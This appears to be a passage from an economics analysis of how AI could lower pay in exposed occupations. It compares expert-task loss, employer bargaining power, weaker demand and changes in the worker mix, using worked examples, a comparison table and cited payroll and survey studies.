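Researchers could test the theory by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI separately for its expert tasks and its other tasks. If the theory is right, pay should fall only where AI does the expert tasks, and new workers in those occupations should have less training than earlier ones. The effect on pay could also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson point out that if robots take over the physical work that software left to warehouse staff, the remaining jobs may become more technical, scarcer and better paid.

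### Employers with more bargaining power

Apollo's explanation requires employers to have some power over pay. If workers could move freely between competing firms, a firm that kept all the gains from AI would lose staff to rivals that shared those gains with workers.

But an employer keeping the gains isn't enough to explain a loss of pay. For example, a worker might be able to earn $40,000 elsewhere and split equally with her employer whatever they gain from working together. The table excludes the cost of AI.

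| | Output with her | Output without her | Her pay | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| AI helps her work | $66,000 | $0 | $53,000 | $13,000 |
| AI also does some of the work alone | $66,000 | $16,000 | $45,000 | $21,000 |

In the second row, the employer keeps half of the gain and her pay still rises. Even if the employer kept all of it, her pay would stay at $50,000. Apollo's method would then show no effect, rather than a loss, if AI didn't affect pay in other occupations.

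Her pay falls only if AI weakens her bargaining position. In the third row, the employer could produce $16,000 of output without her, so losing her would cost less. Her pay drops by 10% even though her output is 10% higher. The employer is still better off with her ($21,000 compared with $16,000), so she keeps her job. This is the version of Apollo's explanation that could account for both of the paper's coefficients.

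Some evidence suggests that employers' power over workers is growing. Azar and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, workers exposed to AI became less likely to change employers, and pay had less effect on whether they left.

Chequer and colleagues describe a force that could instead support pay. In their model, firms need data that workers generate on the job before AI can do part of the work. This gives firms a reason to keep workers and pay them well, for their data as well as their output. The model also implies that a worker's data may eventually help the firm automate her job, so her bargaining position could be strong at first and weaken later. In the Census survey that Chequer and colleagues analyze, 83% of firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 10% had expanded and 6% had cut jobs.

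Employer power could explain larger pay losses among low-paid workers, because people with little saved can't easily hold out for a better offer. The timing fits this explanation less well, because Apollo's "after" period begins in 2023, soon after employers had competed unusually hard for low-paid workers. Employers probably had less power over these workers then than before the pandemic.

If this explanation is right, employers' profit per worker should rise. In the example, it more than doubles. To look for such a rise, researchers would have to compare firms that employ many exposed workers with competitors that employ few.

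### A different mix of workers

Average pay in an occupation can fall when the share of low-paid workers rises, even if no one's pay changes. But the decline in junior hiring pushes average pay up, because beginners earn less than their colleagues.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* describes stable total employment, with fewer young workers and gains for experienced ones. Suppose again that beginners are a tenth of an occupation and earn 30% less than their colleagues. Losing a fifth of them would raise average pay by about 0.6%. If measured pay still fell by 3.1%, pay for workers of the same experience would have fallen by about 3.7%. The change in hiring therefore could not have caused the pay loss Apollo estimates, and would make that estimate too small.

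Some firms may be hiring more beginners. In a July 12 note for Apollo (2026), Slok described a study of 21,559 US firms by the payments company Ramp, in which entry-level jobs rose by about 12% at the firms that spent the most on AI. With no other hiring, that increase would lower average pay by only 0.3% in the same hypothetical occupation. For average pay to fall by 3.1%, the share of beginners would have to double to a fifth of all workers.

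Average pay could also fall if the best-paid people left an occupation, for instance to become managers or take new jobs in AI. This would lower the average most in occupations where pay varies widely. Those are often well-paid professions, so such departures are unlikely to explain larger pay losses in low-paid occupations.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The table shows the predicted effect of each mechanism, acting alone, on an exposed occupation. The profit predictions assume that firms compete for customers, except where employers have power over pay.

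| Mechanism | Pay of people who stay in their jobs | Pay of new hires | Employment | Firms' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | Grows more slowly | Falls first | Falls over time | Little lasting change |
| Loss of expert tasks | Grows more slowly | Falls as less-trained people qualify | Rises | Little lasting change |
| More employer power | Grows more slowly | Falls | Holds | Rise |
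| Different mix | No change | No change for the same experience | Could go either way | No direct effect |

A change in the mix is probably not the whole explanation, because ADP payroll records show that real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs even for people who stayed with the same employer. This is consistent with all three other mechanisms.

Azar and colleagues found a large fall in new hires' pay in exposed occupations. The new workers' education and experience explained very little of that fall, which counts against the idea that less-trained people are entering these jobs. New hires' pay would be more informative if the ADP records confirmed the fall.

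Data on profits would be the best way to distinguish employer power from the other mechanisms, but the evidence on profits is the weakest. Chequer and colleagues have already linked firms' use of AI to their workers' tax records. Adding each firm's profits would let them check whether profits rose most at the firms where exposed workers' pay fell behind.
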